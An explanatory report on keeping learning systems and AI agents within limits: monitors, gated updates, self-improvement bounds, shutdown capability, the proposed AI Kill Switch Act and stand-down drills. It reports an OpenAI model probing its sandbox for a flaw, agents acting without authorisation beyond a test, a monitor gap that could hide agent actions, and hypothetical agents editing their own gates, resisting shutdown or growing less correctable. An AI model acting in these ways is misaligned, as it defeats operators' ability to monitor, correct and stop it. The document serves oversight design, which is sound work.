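- They must allow people to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

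All control systems must let the machine stop once somebody has given the stop command, and protective devices must either remain fully effective or stop the machine.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) requires an outside assessment for safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, but it doesn't define "self-evolving". The definition affects costs because it determines which components need the assessment. Mahler's *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024) treats the term as meaning self-learning. Intertek (2025), a testing company with a commercial interest in a broad reading, argues that it also covers models whose parameters are fixed after training. On that reading, most machines with a neural network would qualify.

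The ordinary meaning of "evolving" favours the narrow reading. In favour of the broad one, Mahler quotes the regulation's reasons for stricter rules, which include dependence on data and opacity, and a frozen network has both. A robot whose language model is frozen but which saves notes and acts on them later falls between the two cases. It can change its behaviour as much as one that retrains, so exempting it would make little sense. Baker McKenzie (2025) expected official guidance in 2026. The ban on hazardous changes to settings applies to every control system, whether or not it is self-evolving.

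Mahler raises a more practical problem with the "task and movement space". The manufacturer can hardly define it permanently at the factory, because users often decide what a robot does and where, and may later add a new arm or new software. Mahler expects technical standards to resolve this.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, and the European Parliament's summary still does, but IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* shows that a correction in July 2023 changed the date. A European Union amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 keeps the corrected date but removes machinery from the direct scope of the EU's AI Act. It also instructs the European Commission to add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms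 that the existing safety requirements apply in the meantime.

One part of section 1.2.1 requires a five-year log of interventions and of new versions of safety software. IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives asked to postpone this requirement to 11 December 2027, but its list of amendments up to late July 2026 does not include a postponement.

### Where the design weakens for general agents

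Auto GCAS guards against only one harm, hitting the ground. It uses a terrain map, and one manoeuvre avoids the ground almost everywhere. An agent that handles a company's correspondence has no comparable map of the harms it could cause, and often no single action that would avoid them.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) examines which rules a monitor can enforce. The classical theory, from 2000, covers rules that are broken at a definite moment, such as "never refund more than the customer paid". A monitor can enforce this rule by blocking any refund that would break it. It can't enforce "answer every complaint eventually", because the agent has never definitely failed while it could still answer later. A deadline of two days makes a breach detectable, but blocking actions still won't produce an answer. Later work showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can hold an action back and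 release it afterwards, as when software keeps an e-mail until a manager has approved it.

Agents put strain on this theory in four ways:

- The monitor may have to judge something that it can get wrong, such as whether a message is misleading.
- Some effects can't be reversed.
- An action can carry any amount of data, so a permitted e-mail may contain a whole customer file.
- Text from strangers can influence what the agent proposes.

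*What Can Be Enforced?* therefore uses "certified" in a narrow sense. A certified guarantee either holds only if the judgements it relies on are correct, or bounds the risk under stated statistical assumptions. Neither kind shows that the agent's actions are safe in every sense. The water tank's guarantee also holds only if the flow rates are right, but a plumber can measure those, while nobody has a comparable instrument for checking whether an e-mail is misleading.

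The other weakness is the fallback. Refusing the action and waiting is enough for many agents, but not for one that is halfway through a job, such as moving customer records from one database to another. If the monitor stops it there, some records may be in both databases and some in neither, and an old script that has no information about the move can't take over.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* mentions designs that don't assume the fallback is safe. Such a design can check before each step that a safe way back still exists. Similarly, when an agent is moving records, an operator can set the database to accept the next batch only if there is a recent backup that someone has successfully restored.

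## Limiting how far and how fast the system may change

A monitor can block a bad action, but the learned component that produced it can still change into something nobody has tested. An operator can therefore also limit which parts of the system may change, by how much, how often and after what test. Aircraft engineers faced this problem in the 1960s with an autopilot that adjusted itself in flight.

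### The X-15 accident

On 15 November 1967, an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up in flight, and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, a review for NASA by Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), calls this the first and only loss of a crew in an aircraft or spacecraft with an adaptive flight control system, which changes its own settings as it flies.

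An autopilot's gain is the setting that determines how far it moves the control surfaces to correct a given error. If the gain is too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly, and if it is too high, each correction overshoots and the aircraft starts to oscillate. The right gain depends on air density, because a surface has to move much further in thin air to have the same effect. One of the three X-15s had an autopilot that adjusted its own gain, the MH-96, built by Minneapolis Honeywell. The autopilots in the other two did not adjust theirs.

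In 2008 Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed how it worked. A filter picked out the part of the autopilot's output that swung back and forth about once every two seconds, where they expected instability to show first. A small computer then calculated

*y* = size of that oscillation − acceptable size.

The computer lowered the gain when *y* was positive and raised it otherwise. The gain therefore stayed as high as it could without visible instability, which made the aircraft responsive at every speed and altitude. Pilots generally rated this X-15 at least as highly as the other two, especially during re-entry. But the method left almost no margin. The turbine's trip setting is ten percentage points below the speed its rotor can withstand, whereas the MH-96 raised the gain to the edge of instability and kept it there. Sometimes the gain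 went past that edge in flight, and the aircraft's swings then grew instead of dying away because the mechanism and the electronics had limits of their own.

During Adams's climb, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls. The aircraft's heading drifted, and at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet the nose was 15 degrees too far to the right. It then entered a spin at Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin at about 118,000 feet, but he was then upside down in a dive at Mach 4.7. According to NASA's short account, the adaptive system made the aircraft oscillate as it fell into thicker air. Dydek and colleagues report that it broke apart at about 65,000 feet, under a vertical acceleration of 15 times gravity.

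The oscillation started after the spin, so it can't have caused the spin, but it probably took away the pilot's last chance to roll upright and pull out. NASA's later analyses point to several simultaneous failures behind the earlier loss of control. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, blame failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, which affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion, and oversights in the design of his displays and controls.

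Dydek and colleagues give the autopilot a larger role. They simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface and found that the MH-96 could not adjust well enough to compensate. Their simulated aircraft drifted, left its planned path and spun, much as the real one had. However, they chose the 80% figure themselves, and they used a simple program in place of the pilot, so the simulation could not show how misleading instruments affected Adams. Orr and colleagues worked from reconstructed flight data, which makes their account of the causes more convincing. In both accounts, the adaptive system behaved badly in conditions its designers had not allowed for.

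### Bounds on adaptation

According to *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), engineers first pursued adaptive control in the hope of better performance, then moved towards controllers they could prove stable after hard lessons about the trade-off between performance and stability.

The first proofs assumed that the aircraft behaved like its mathematical model. Real aircraft also bend, their hydraulics lag, and their sensors are noisy. In the 1980s control theorists showed that such unmodelled effects could push a controller's adjusted parameters slowly further and further out until a system with a stability proof became unstable. They developed several remedies:

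- Give each adjusted parameter a fixed range. If the range ends at 2.0 and the parameter is at 1.95, an update of +0.2 moves it only to 2.0.
- Stop adapting when the error is no larger than the noise, because there is nothing to learn from it.
- Pull the parameters gently back towards values known to work.

Dydek and colleagues designed an adaptive controller for the X-15, whose control surfaces can't deflect more than 30 degrees. Once a surface reaches that limit, the aircraft will keep missing its target whatever the controller does, and a naive controller would keep adapting in response to the remaining error. Dydek's controller calculates how much of the error comes from the limit, subtracts it and adapts only to the rest. It also starts from an ordinary controller with gains worked out in advance for many flight conditions, so adaptation only has to correct what that controller gets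 wrong.

In simulation, the new design handled the fault that the MH-96 could not. Dydek and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that with modern controllers all of the nearly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. They tested the controller on a loss of control effectiveness, which is the kind of fault they had designed it for, and it would not have repaired the instruments.

These remedies carry over to software better than the mathematics does. Nobody has equations that predict how a new line in an agent's memory will change its behaviour, but an operator can still limit the size of a change, ignore weak evidence and prefer versions close to one that has worked.

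### Freezing the system after training

The strictest rule is to allow no learning once the system is in use. The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers models that learn before approval and are frozen when EASA approves them. It does not cover learning in operation, so a manufacturer that wanted it would have no agreed way to show that it was safe. The manufacturer can still collect data in flight, retrain the model on the ground and submit the result as a new version.

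Freezing a learned system keeps its test results valid for longer, and it is a sensible default for a system that could kill people within seconds. But a frozen system can't adapt as the world changes. *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal—Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) measured this problem on a laboratory copy of a reactor's cooling system. Its surrogate model, a fast learned substitute for a slow physical simulation, uses the last 60 seconds of measurements to forecast 77 temperatures, pressures and flow rates for the next ten seconds.

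The researchers trained the model on normal running, reduced power and a loss of electricity, then froze it and ran it on two new situations. In one, an added pipe carried heat away by a new route. The average error was 2.91 on the original records and 7.06 in the new situations. Some of that gap is expected because the model had trained on the original records. But the forecasts were above the researchers' warning level 56.8% of the time, and an operator relying on the frozen model would have had poor forecasts when the plant was behaving unusually.

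Fully freezing an agent built on a language model means fixing its instructions, memory, tools and harness as well as its parameters. The agent then can't remember, for example, a customer's new address, so most operators will want to let some part of it change.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise some changes to a device in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without another review.

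In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for three parts in a predetermined change control plan for a device that uses AI. The first describes each planned modification. The second is a protocol that states what data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the model, which results the new version must achieve and how users will receive it. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and compares the modified device with the original. The manufacturer doesn't release a version that fails its test. A change outside the plan generally needs a new submission, and no plan may change what the device is for.

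Suppose a company sells software that detects an irregular heartbeat. Its plan could allow retraining on recordings from a new sensor, provided the new version still finds at least 95% of the irregular rhythms in a fixed set of patients and raises no more false alarms than the original. The plan would not cover detecting a second disease.

Comparing each version with the original matters because, if each only had to be at most 1% worse than the one before, ten updates could make the device almost 10% worse without any of them failing. The broker has the same problem with many small orders that each move the price a little.

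The FDA was using the idea before it appeared in law. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that tells a nurse or doctor how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol for future changes. The protocol has to state how large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and give the measures, pass marks and methods for testing the changes it covers.

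This works well for a device with one job and a supply of cases with known answers. An agent that writes its own memory is harder to limit this way, since nobody can list its future notes. But a company can decide in advance which kinds of note are allowed. The purchasing agent might record delivery times and prices freely, while the manager would have to approve any note about which orders need sign-off. EU machinery law similarly forbids a learning machine to change its settings in ways that create a hazard.

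### Updating through gates

In the FDA's scheme, people carry out each update, which may take weeks. Lim and colleagues automated the whole process for their cooling-system model. The current model, the champion, makes all the forecasts while other models, the challengers, train in the background. A challenger replaces the champion only if it passes fixed tests.

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Warning | Average error of 5 or more |
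| Critical | Average error of 8 or more |
| Small update of the champion | Four warnings in a row, and at least 16 samples to learn from |
| Training of challengers | Two critical readings in a row, or eight warnings with evidence that conditions have changed |
| Waiting period | Four evaluation windows after a small update, six after retraining, twelve after a failed small update |
| Promotion | Average error lower by at least 0.02, and no worsening in large errors, frequency of warnings or implausible forecasts |
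| Rollback | Return to the last stable champion if a forecast isn't a finite number or if too many are physically implausible |

Waiting periods between updates limit how fast the system can change. Without them, the system might update again before the effect of the last update was visible, and nobody could tell which update had helped. An operator can base the length of the waiting period on how long it takes to notice a bad change. If customers usually complain about a wrong order three days later, a system that changes its ordering rules every night will have changed them three times before the first complaint arrives.

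The software also limits how much a small update can change the model. It blends the new parameters with the old ones and rejects the update if the forecasts shift too much. The blending resembles the control theorists' pull towards known values.

In the most elaborate version, five agents built on language models monitored the errors, suggested causes, chose which kinds of challenger to train and could object to a promotion. They could not promote a model, because the final decision followed the fixed rules.

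| Method | Average error | Time above warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 7.06 | 56.8% |
| Scheduled background training | 6.96 | 54.1% |
| Fixed rules alone | 6.54 | 46.4% |
| Fixed rules, background training and five agents | 5.72 | 35.8% |

The full system clearly beat the frozen model. It also beat the fixed rules on average, but the evidence for this is weak because the experiment used only two situations with three runs each, and the uncertainty ranges of the adaptive methods overlap. Scheduled training alone achieved almost nothing, so more frequent retraining isn't automatically better. Even the best method had an average error above the warning level of 5.

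The full system promoted thirteen challengers across its six runs. In one run the error in the promotion test fell from 8.60 to 5.64 at the first replacement and from 4.74 to 3.16 at the second. The final models also had a lower error on the original records than the first champion, 1.96 instead of 2.91, so on average the replacements had not reduced accuracy under the old conditions, although some individual measurements got worse.

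Two of the rules look too lenient for a system that could do harm. A gain of 0.02 on an error of about 7 is less than a third of one percent, and a challenger has to show it over only two evaluation windows, so it could be promoted by luck. Lim and colleagues had also switched off a rule that would have restored the old model if critical errors persisted. As tested, the system would not have rolled back a promoted model whose forecasts were plausible but badly wrong, and would have kept it until a better challenger arrived.

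### A limit on what the system can become

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) show that how much better a new version has to look to count as a real improvement depends on all the versions the agent could have chosen, as well as on the one it did choose.

Their theorem uses a measure of capacity called the VC dimension. For a family of models that answer yes or no, it is the size of the largest set of cases for which some model in the family can match the answers, whatever they are. For example, a learner might sort points on a line with a polynomial curve, answering yes wherever the curve is above zero. A straight line, of degree 1, can match any answers for two points, and each extra degree adds one point. A curve of degree 99 can therefore match any answers for 100 points, even ones chosen by flipping coins, so a perfect score on those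 points is no evidence that the curve will be right about the next one.

A learner might raise the degree of its polynomial whenever doing so improves its score. Each step looks reasonable, but without an upper limit on the degree, the learner can eventually fit any data. According to the theorem, a learner that modifies itself keeps its guarantee of learning from a finite number of examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the whole set of models it could reach has bounded capacity.

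The limit needs to cover the whole set of models the agent can reach, because limiting each version separately doesn't limit the agent. A family that contains a single model has a capacity of zero, since it can match only one set of answers. But an agent that can switch to any such family can reach every model.

A coding agent can have the same problem. It might add a repair loop, then code templates, then a planner, keeping each one because more of the visible tests pass. After enough rounds, it may have fitted itself to those tests without getting better at programming.

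Wang and colleagues propose two gates for each change:

1. On validation data the agent has not trained on, the new version's error must be lower by at least 2*ε* + *τ*. Here *ε* is how far a measured error may be from the true one, and *τ* is the smallest real improvement worth having.
2. The new version must belong to a family of models with a fixed maximum capacity, chosen before anyone looks at the validation data.

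The *ε* counts twice because the test may overstate the old version's error and understate the new one's. If *ε* is 2 percentage points and *τ* is 1, an agent with a measured error of 20% may adopt a new version only if that version's measured error is 15% or less. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least one point, which also limits the number of changes. If the true error starts at 20% and the best model in the family has an error of 10%, the agent can make at most ten changes.

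### How far the theorem reaches

The proof assumes that the data come independently from one unchanging source and that the validation data are separate from the training data. A purchasing agent breaks the first assumption as soon as suppliers react to how it buys. The analysis also treats one kind of change at a time. An agent that changes its memory, tools and workflow together needs a limit on everything it can reach by combining those changes, and Wang and colleagues consider how to measure this usably an open problem.

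For present agents, guaranteeing that measured error is close to true error takes a very large number of test tasks, even in a simple case. Suppose the model is frozen and the agent can rewrite only one memory file of at most 1,000 bytes, about the length of a long paragraph. The number of possible files is finite, so the capacity is at most 8,000. But the standard formula calls for about 1.1 million test tasks to be 95% sure that the measured error is within five percentage points of the true error for every file the agent might write. If the agent can retrain a model with billions of parameters, this kind of guarantee is infeasible.

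An agent without a cap loses the theorem's guarantee, but it won't necessarily fail. Large neural networks often do far better on new data than worst-case theory predicts, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A low error means that the agent is safe only if the tests measure the harm an operator cares about. The theorem is more useful as a reason to keep the editable part of an agent small and to distrust a long series of improvements measured on the same tests.

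The agent also has to be prevented from changing the gates, since an agent rewarded for its score would gain by loosening them. If it may edit a gate, another safeguard has to protect that gate, and that safeguard needs protection in turn. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. In practice, the gates need to be as separate from the agent as any other monitor.

### Whether the system can still be corrected

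The same researchers, Wang, Dorchen and Jin, have since argued in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) that even good limits on behaviour are incomplete, because an agent that can alter how it learns can pass every current test and still become harder to correct later. They call the quality it loses "teachability".

In the simplest example, a learner receives a reward for doing its task and corrections from people. If it gradually gives corrections less weight, its work may keep improving while each correction has less effect. An agent could also lose the concepts it needs to understand a correction, or start to reject changes that would make it easier to correct. All of this can happen without hostility, because corrections can get in the way of the reward.

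The argument rests on a small experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained a model on an artificial sorting task, either up to a fixed total amount of adjustment or well past it. The two versions were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%. When both then received the same corrections, the version that stopped at the limit gained 0.50 percentage points on new cases and the overtrained one gained 0.44. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, and neither model was modifying itself. At most, the result illustrates how a system could keep its skill while becoming less correctable, and it is not evidence that this happens in present agents.

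One objection to relying on the agent to keep learning from people is that hard limits are safer. Wang and colleagues agree that such limits are often the best immediate defence, but reply that they restrict what the agent does now, not how it will respond to correction later. This argument is strong against relying on instructions, training or a good test record, because all of these depend on the agent. It is weaker against the bank's $5,000 ceiling, which works just as well on an agent that has stopped learning. An operator who has kept an earlier version that still responds to correction can also go back to it. The agent's ability to keep learning from people matters most when the earlier version is gone, or when going back would lose months of useful learning.

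Operators could use a fixed correction test sooner than the other proposals. After each change, the operator gives a copy of the agent the same small set of corrections and measures how much its behaviour improves on related cases the corrections did not mention. If a purchasing agent once needed five examples to learn that a supplier was off limits and now needs 20, the operator has reason to stop further changes, even if every order so far has been fine.

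### Agents that rewrite their own software

For agents that revise their own harness, Wei and colleagues recommend a cheaper check than a guarantee for every version the agent might reach. It covers only the candidates that somebody actually tests, but each round needs fresh tasks that played no part in producing them. On a scale where a completely failed task counts as 1, the measured improvement has to exceed

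√(2 ln(*KT*/*δ*) / *m*),

where *K* is the number of candidates per round, *T* the number of rounds, *m* the number of fresh tasks in each round and *δ* the accepted chance of ever adopting a version that isn't better.

A company that can't collect thousands of new test tasks every night has a good statistical reason to let its agent change less often. If the agent tries four new versions a night for 50 nights and the company accepts a 5% chance of a mistake, 1,000 fresh tasks a night can confirm only improvements of about 13 percentage points or more. Confirming a five-point improvement takes about 6,600 tasks a night, or 330,000 in total. If the company instead tests one version a month for a year, it needs about 4,400 tasks a month, or 53,000 in total. The formula assumes the worst case, and more precise formulas require fewer tasks when two versions mostly give the same results.

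The total of small losses also needs a limit. If each change may make the agent half a percentage point worse at its older tasks, 20 changes can make it ten points worse. Average performance can improve while performance on one kind of task declines, so Wei and colleagues want separate checks for each group of tasks. The test also has to be accurate. If an automatic judge's score for each version may be off by two points, the measured improvement has to be four points larger than otherwise required, because the errors in the two scores can add up.

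For the running system, they recommend keeping the final assessment, emergency stops, authorisation checks and limits on force and speed where the agent cannot edit them. Like the national cyber agencies, they want an agent's access to be minimal and temporary, and add that creating a new tool must not give the agent new authority. For example, if it writes a program that can send payments, the program should have no access to the bank until a person grants it. New versions should reach users in stages, with a record of which version took which action.

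They also warn against expecting too much from rollback. Restoring the old code does not remove a faulty procedure that the agent has copied into its memory, a saved skill or a cache, so the operator has to restore those as well. Other teams may have adopted the procedure, and somebody has to find them. Fixing the software does not undo effects outside it, such as a robot's worn joint, an injured worker or a patient who missed the period in which treatment would have helped. A person wrongly refused a benefit by the faulty version goes without it until someone reopens the case.

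## What happens at the limit, and how to test and restart

A system will at some point reach one of its limits, however carefully its operator controls changes. Refusing the action that crossed the limit may be enough, or the whole system may have to stop. If it does, someone must confirm that it has stopped and decide when it may run again.

### Six responses, from a warning to a shutdown

| Response | When it is right | What can still go wrong |
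|---|---|---|
| Warn | The harm is slow or easy to reverse, and someone reads the warnings | Everything, until a person acts |
| Slow down | The harm takes many actions, and people need time to look | One large harmful action |
| Remove a permission | The trouble comes from one tool or account | Misuse of the permissions that remain |
| Hold for approval | A few actions are hard to undo, and a person can judge each one | Whatever the person approves by mistake |
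| Switch to a fallback | The work has to continue, but the agent can't be trusted with it | The fallback's own errors |
| Shut down | Nobody knows the cause, the trouble is spreading, or the agent has interfered with its monitoring | Effects that the agent has already set in motion |

If the purchasing agent starts sending strange e-mails to suppliers, the company can take away its e-mail account and let it keep comparing prices. But if the agent has tampered with a log or a sensor, the company should shut it down, because milder responses depend on the company still being able to see what the agent is doing.

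When a system can do harm quickly, it is safer to begin with a severe response and relax it once somebody understands the problem. If staff work up the list from the mildest response, and need ten minutes to see that each one isn't working, they won't reach a shutdown until 50 minutes after the warning. In that time, the ten refund agents described earlier could pay out up to $600,000, at $12,000 a minute.

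A single blocked action is often harmless, but repeated attempts to get past the block are a reason to respond more strongly. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, so it could submit a change to a software project. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI concluded that watching individual actions is no longer enough for models that work for hours or days. An operator could also count the attempts and, after the third, remove the tool or pause the agent.

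### What a stop leaves running

Suppose the company stops its purchasing agent at noon. That morning the agent scheduled a payment for 6 PM, set up a weekly order with a supplier, asked a shipping company's agent to redirect a delivery, and started a script on a rented computer. All of these can continue without the model, so the bank will still send the payment at 6 PM.

Staff have to stop three things: the model's next decision, the agent's access to other systems, and the instructions it has already given. Stopping the model prevents further decisions. To end the agent's access, staff have to cancel passwords and close open sessions. Stopping instructions already given takes longest, because people may have to contact other organisations. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI's review of its models' activity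 since the Hugging Face incident led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

The work is easier if the operator prepares for it. The software that carries out the agent's tool calls can record every scheduled job, standing order and delegated task, along with the command that cancels it. It can also set expiry times, so that a weekly order lapses unless a running agent or a person renews it. But useful orders will also lapse if the agent is down for an ordinary repair and nobody renews them.

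The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued advice on agentic AI systems on 20 August 2026. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* links the advice to the incidents in AISI's July tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting both its network access and its connection to the model. An operator may need to cut both because an agent without the model can't choose a new action, but a script it has already started may keep using the network.

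The NCSC also advises organisations to:

- give each agent its own identity, which makes it possible to cancel one agent's access without disabling the others
- count access keys and logged-in sessions as part of the "blast radius", the area that a failure could damage
- name the people responsible for the agent's operation, and watch higher-risk activity in real time
- block network connections by default and allow only those the task requires
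- avoid relying only on safeguards built into the model or the agent software.

This is interim advice, which the NCSC intends to replace with formal guidance. As reported, it sets no time for "immediately".

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran on 23 July 2026, covers much of the same ground in legal language. It is a useful example of a shutdown specification because it states who must be able to stop what, and when the government may order a shutdown.

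The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company only if the company operates such a system, or a product that contains one, and offers it to others. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. The purchasing company would not be covered, although the supplier of its model might be.

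A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

1. stop the system's inference, which means stop the model from producing output
2. end users' access to the system
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
4. shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder, graduated measures for a "credible risk" of an incident. These include slowing the system or reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the system, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. They are close to the responses in the table above, but the final rules could leave them out because the bill requires the Secretary only to consider them.

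Four kinds of incident would allow the Secretary to order a company to act:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
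- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting hold of its own parameters without permission. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's parameters and records, warn users, and confirm that it has complied. The government then verifies compliance by audit, inspection or other means. This check is one of the bill's best features, because a company can be wrong about what it has stopped, as OpenAI was in July.

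The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it has to obey in the meantime. Defying an order can cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

### Triggers that wait for harm

Only the second kind of incident requires deaths or damage. That trigger comes too late for fast harm. Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute, a rate at which damage would reach $100 million in roughly ten minutes. An official could hardly have heard of the problem in that time, let alone consulted two others. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident.

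The trigger can still limit harm that continues for days, or stop it from happening again. The other three triggers can come earlier, because a system may resist a shutdown order before it has hurt anyone. But each requires an incident that "has occurred", and somebody has to notice it. Concealment is the hardest to notice, since a system that hides its actions well leaves little for a monitor to find.

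The loss-of-control trigger is also broad. Read literally, it could cover a customer-service agent that hands out refunds to get good ratings, because nobody intended it to pursue ratings. The Secretary's response must be proportionate, so a shutdown over refunds is unlikely, but the definition is still too loose for a company to build an automatic trip around it.

A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government act sooner. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This deals with the timing problem, but more orders would be based on predictions that turn out to be wrong. Even this power would be too slow for harm that takes minutes. The company needs its own automatic trip for that, and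 a government order is better understood as a backup for when the company will not or cannot stop.

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he would have to introduce it again.

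Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", and the break-in began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test legally ended when the agents left the controlled environment. The bill also measures a covered system by its computing cost, so an unreleased model could qualify if its developer already sells others. The sponsors evidently want to cover such cases. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a press release, names the incident as a reason for the bill, but also refers to "deployed" models. Congress could settle the question by stating that the exclusion ends when a system affects anyone outside the test.

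Another objection is that a developer can switch off the model on its own computers, but not copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. When updating the definitions, the bill requires the Secretary to consider how a company distributes its model's parameters, but this does not solve the problem. Shutting down the model also wouldn't cancel instructions that the agents had already sent to other services, so the rules would have to require a record of outstanding jobs as well as an off switch.

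Even a shutdown that works perfectly may harm services that depend on the model. If a hospital uses the model to sort urgent messages, stopping it without warning delays them. The bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and it sensibly includes the option of moving work to a backup. But the hospital has to have that backup ready, and the bill places its duties on the developer, not the hospital.

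### When the protection does the harm

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of the Airbus A330's three air data units began sending false readings. Some showed the nose dangerously high relative to the aircraft's path through the air. The flight computers activated stall protection and pushed the nose down.

In its final report of 2011, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau explains why three units were not enough. To ignore a brief false reading, the computers kept using the last good values for 1.2 seconds, but they could accept a second false reading if it was present just as that period ended. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw most people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. This was the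 only known case of the flaw affecting the path of an A330 or A340 in more than 28 million flight hours.

The stall protection had to move the aircraft, so a false alarm was itself dangerous. A payment limit that refuses an order usually does less damage when it is wrong, because the order can go out later. Operators should be more careful with automatic responses that delete data, cancel everyone's passwords or transfer work elsewhere. For these it makes sense to require agreement between sensors that can't fail in the same way, or to refuse new actions first and let a person take the more drastic step.

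Sometimes the expectation of a protective action causes trouble. In January 2016, China introduced halts for its whole stock market. If the CSI 300, an index of large companies, moved 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7%, trading stopped for the day. On 4 January, the rule's first trading day, the index fell 5% soon after lunch and reached 7% within minutes of reopening. On 7 January it passed both levels in the first half hour, and investors could trade for only about 14 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

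The regulator said that the halts had not been the main cause of the fall but had produced a "magnet effect". Traders who expect a halt may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later, and their sales bring the halt closer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this effect mathematically. Prices in the model swing more widely as the market nears a halt, which makes the halt more likely.

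Evidence from real markets is mixed on whether prices speed up as they approach a limit. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) studied the Taiwan exchange, which limited how far each share could move in a day. It found clear evidence that prices sped up near the upper limit, but only weak evidence for the lower limit. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into a short auction. The difference makes sense, since traders have less reason to rush if they can still trade at the limit.

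US markets halted four times in March 2020, each time after a fall of 7%. The next level is 13%, which the index did not reach on any of those days. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had calmed the market. China's two levels were only two percentage points apart, so a small further fall after the first halt closed the market. The narrow gap was probably the clearest design mistake, though two days are too few to separate its effect from that of investors' fear.

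Operators of agents can avoid the same mistake by leaving enough room between the two limits for the first response to take effect before the second begins. If an agent slows down at $30,000 of refunds and stops at $31,000, the slowdown has almost no chance to help. People also react to limits they can see. A manager who knows that every order will need approval once the day's total passes $4,000 may rush several through when it reaches $3,900. Nobody has shown that language-model agents rush in this way, but an operator can test for it by comparing how fast an agent works when it can and can't see its remaining allowance.

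### Drills on the whole chain

A drill should start with simulated harmful behaviour and end when someone has confirmed that the learned system has stopped. Testing each part of the protection system separately may not reveal that the connection between two working parts has failed or, as at Knight Capital, is missing.

The purchasing company might plant a fake supplier and have a copy of its agent try to send the supplier $6,000 at 2 AM on a Sunday. Staff would record when the sensor detected the attempt, when a person saw the alert, when somebody gave the order to stop and when the last activity ended. Then they would try the agent's old passwords, look for scheduled jobs and ask the bank whether anything was still pending. Homeland Security News Wire calls this test a "stand-down drill". It should include all the agents that work together, since one may continue a task that another began.

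Starting a drill from the behaviour matters because a flaw can prevent the alarm from going off. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from the monitor. A drill that began by setting off the alarm would not have revealed this weakness.

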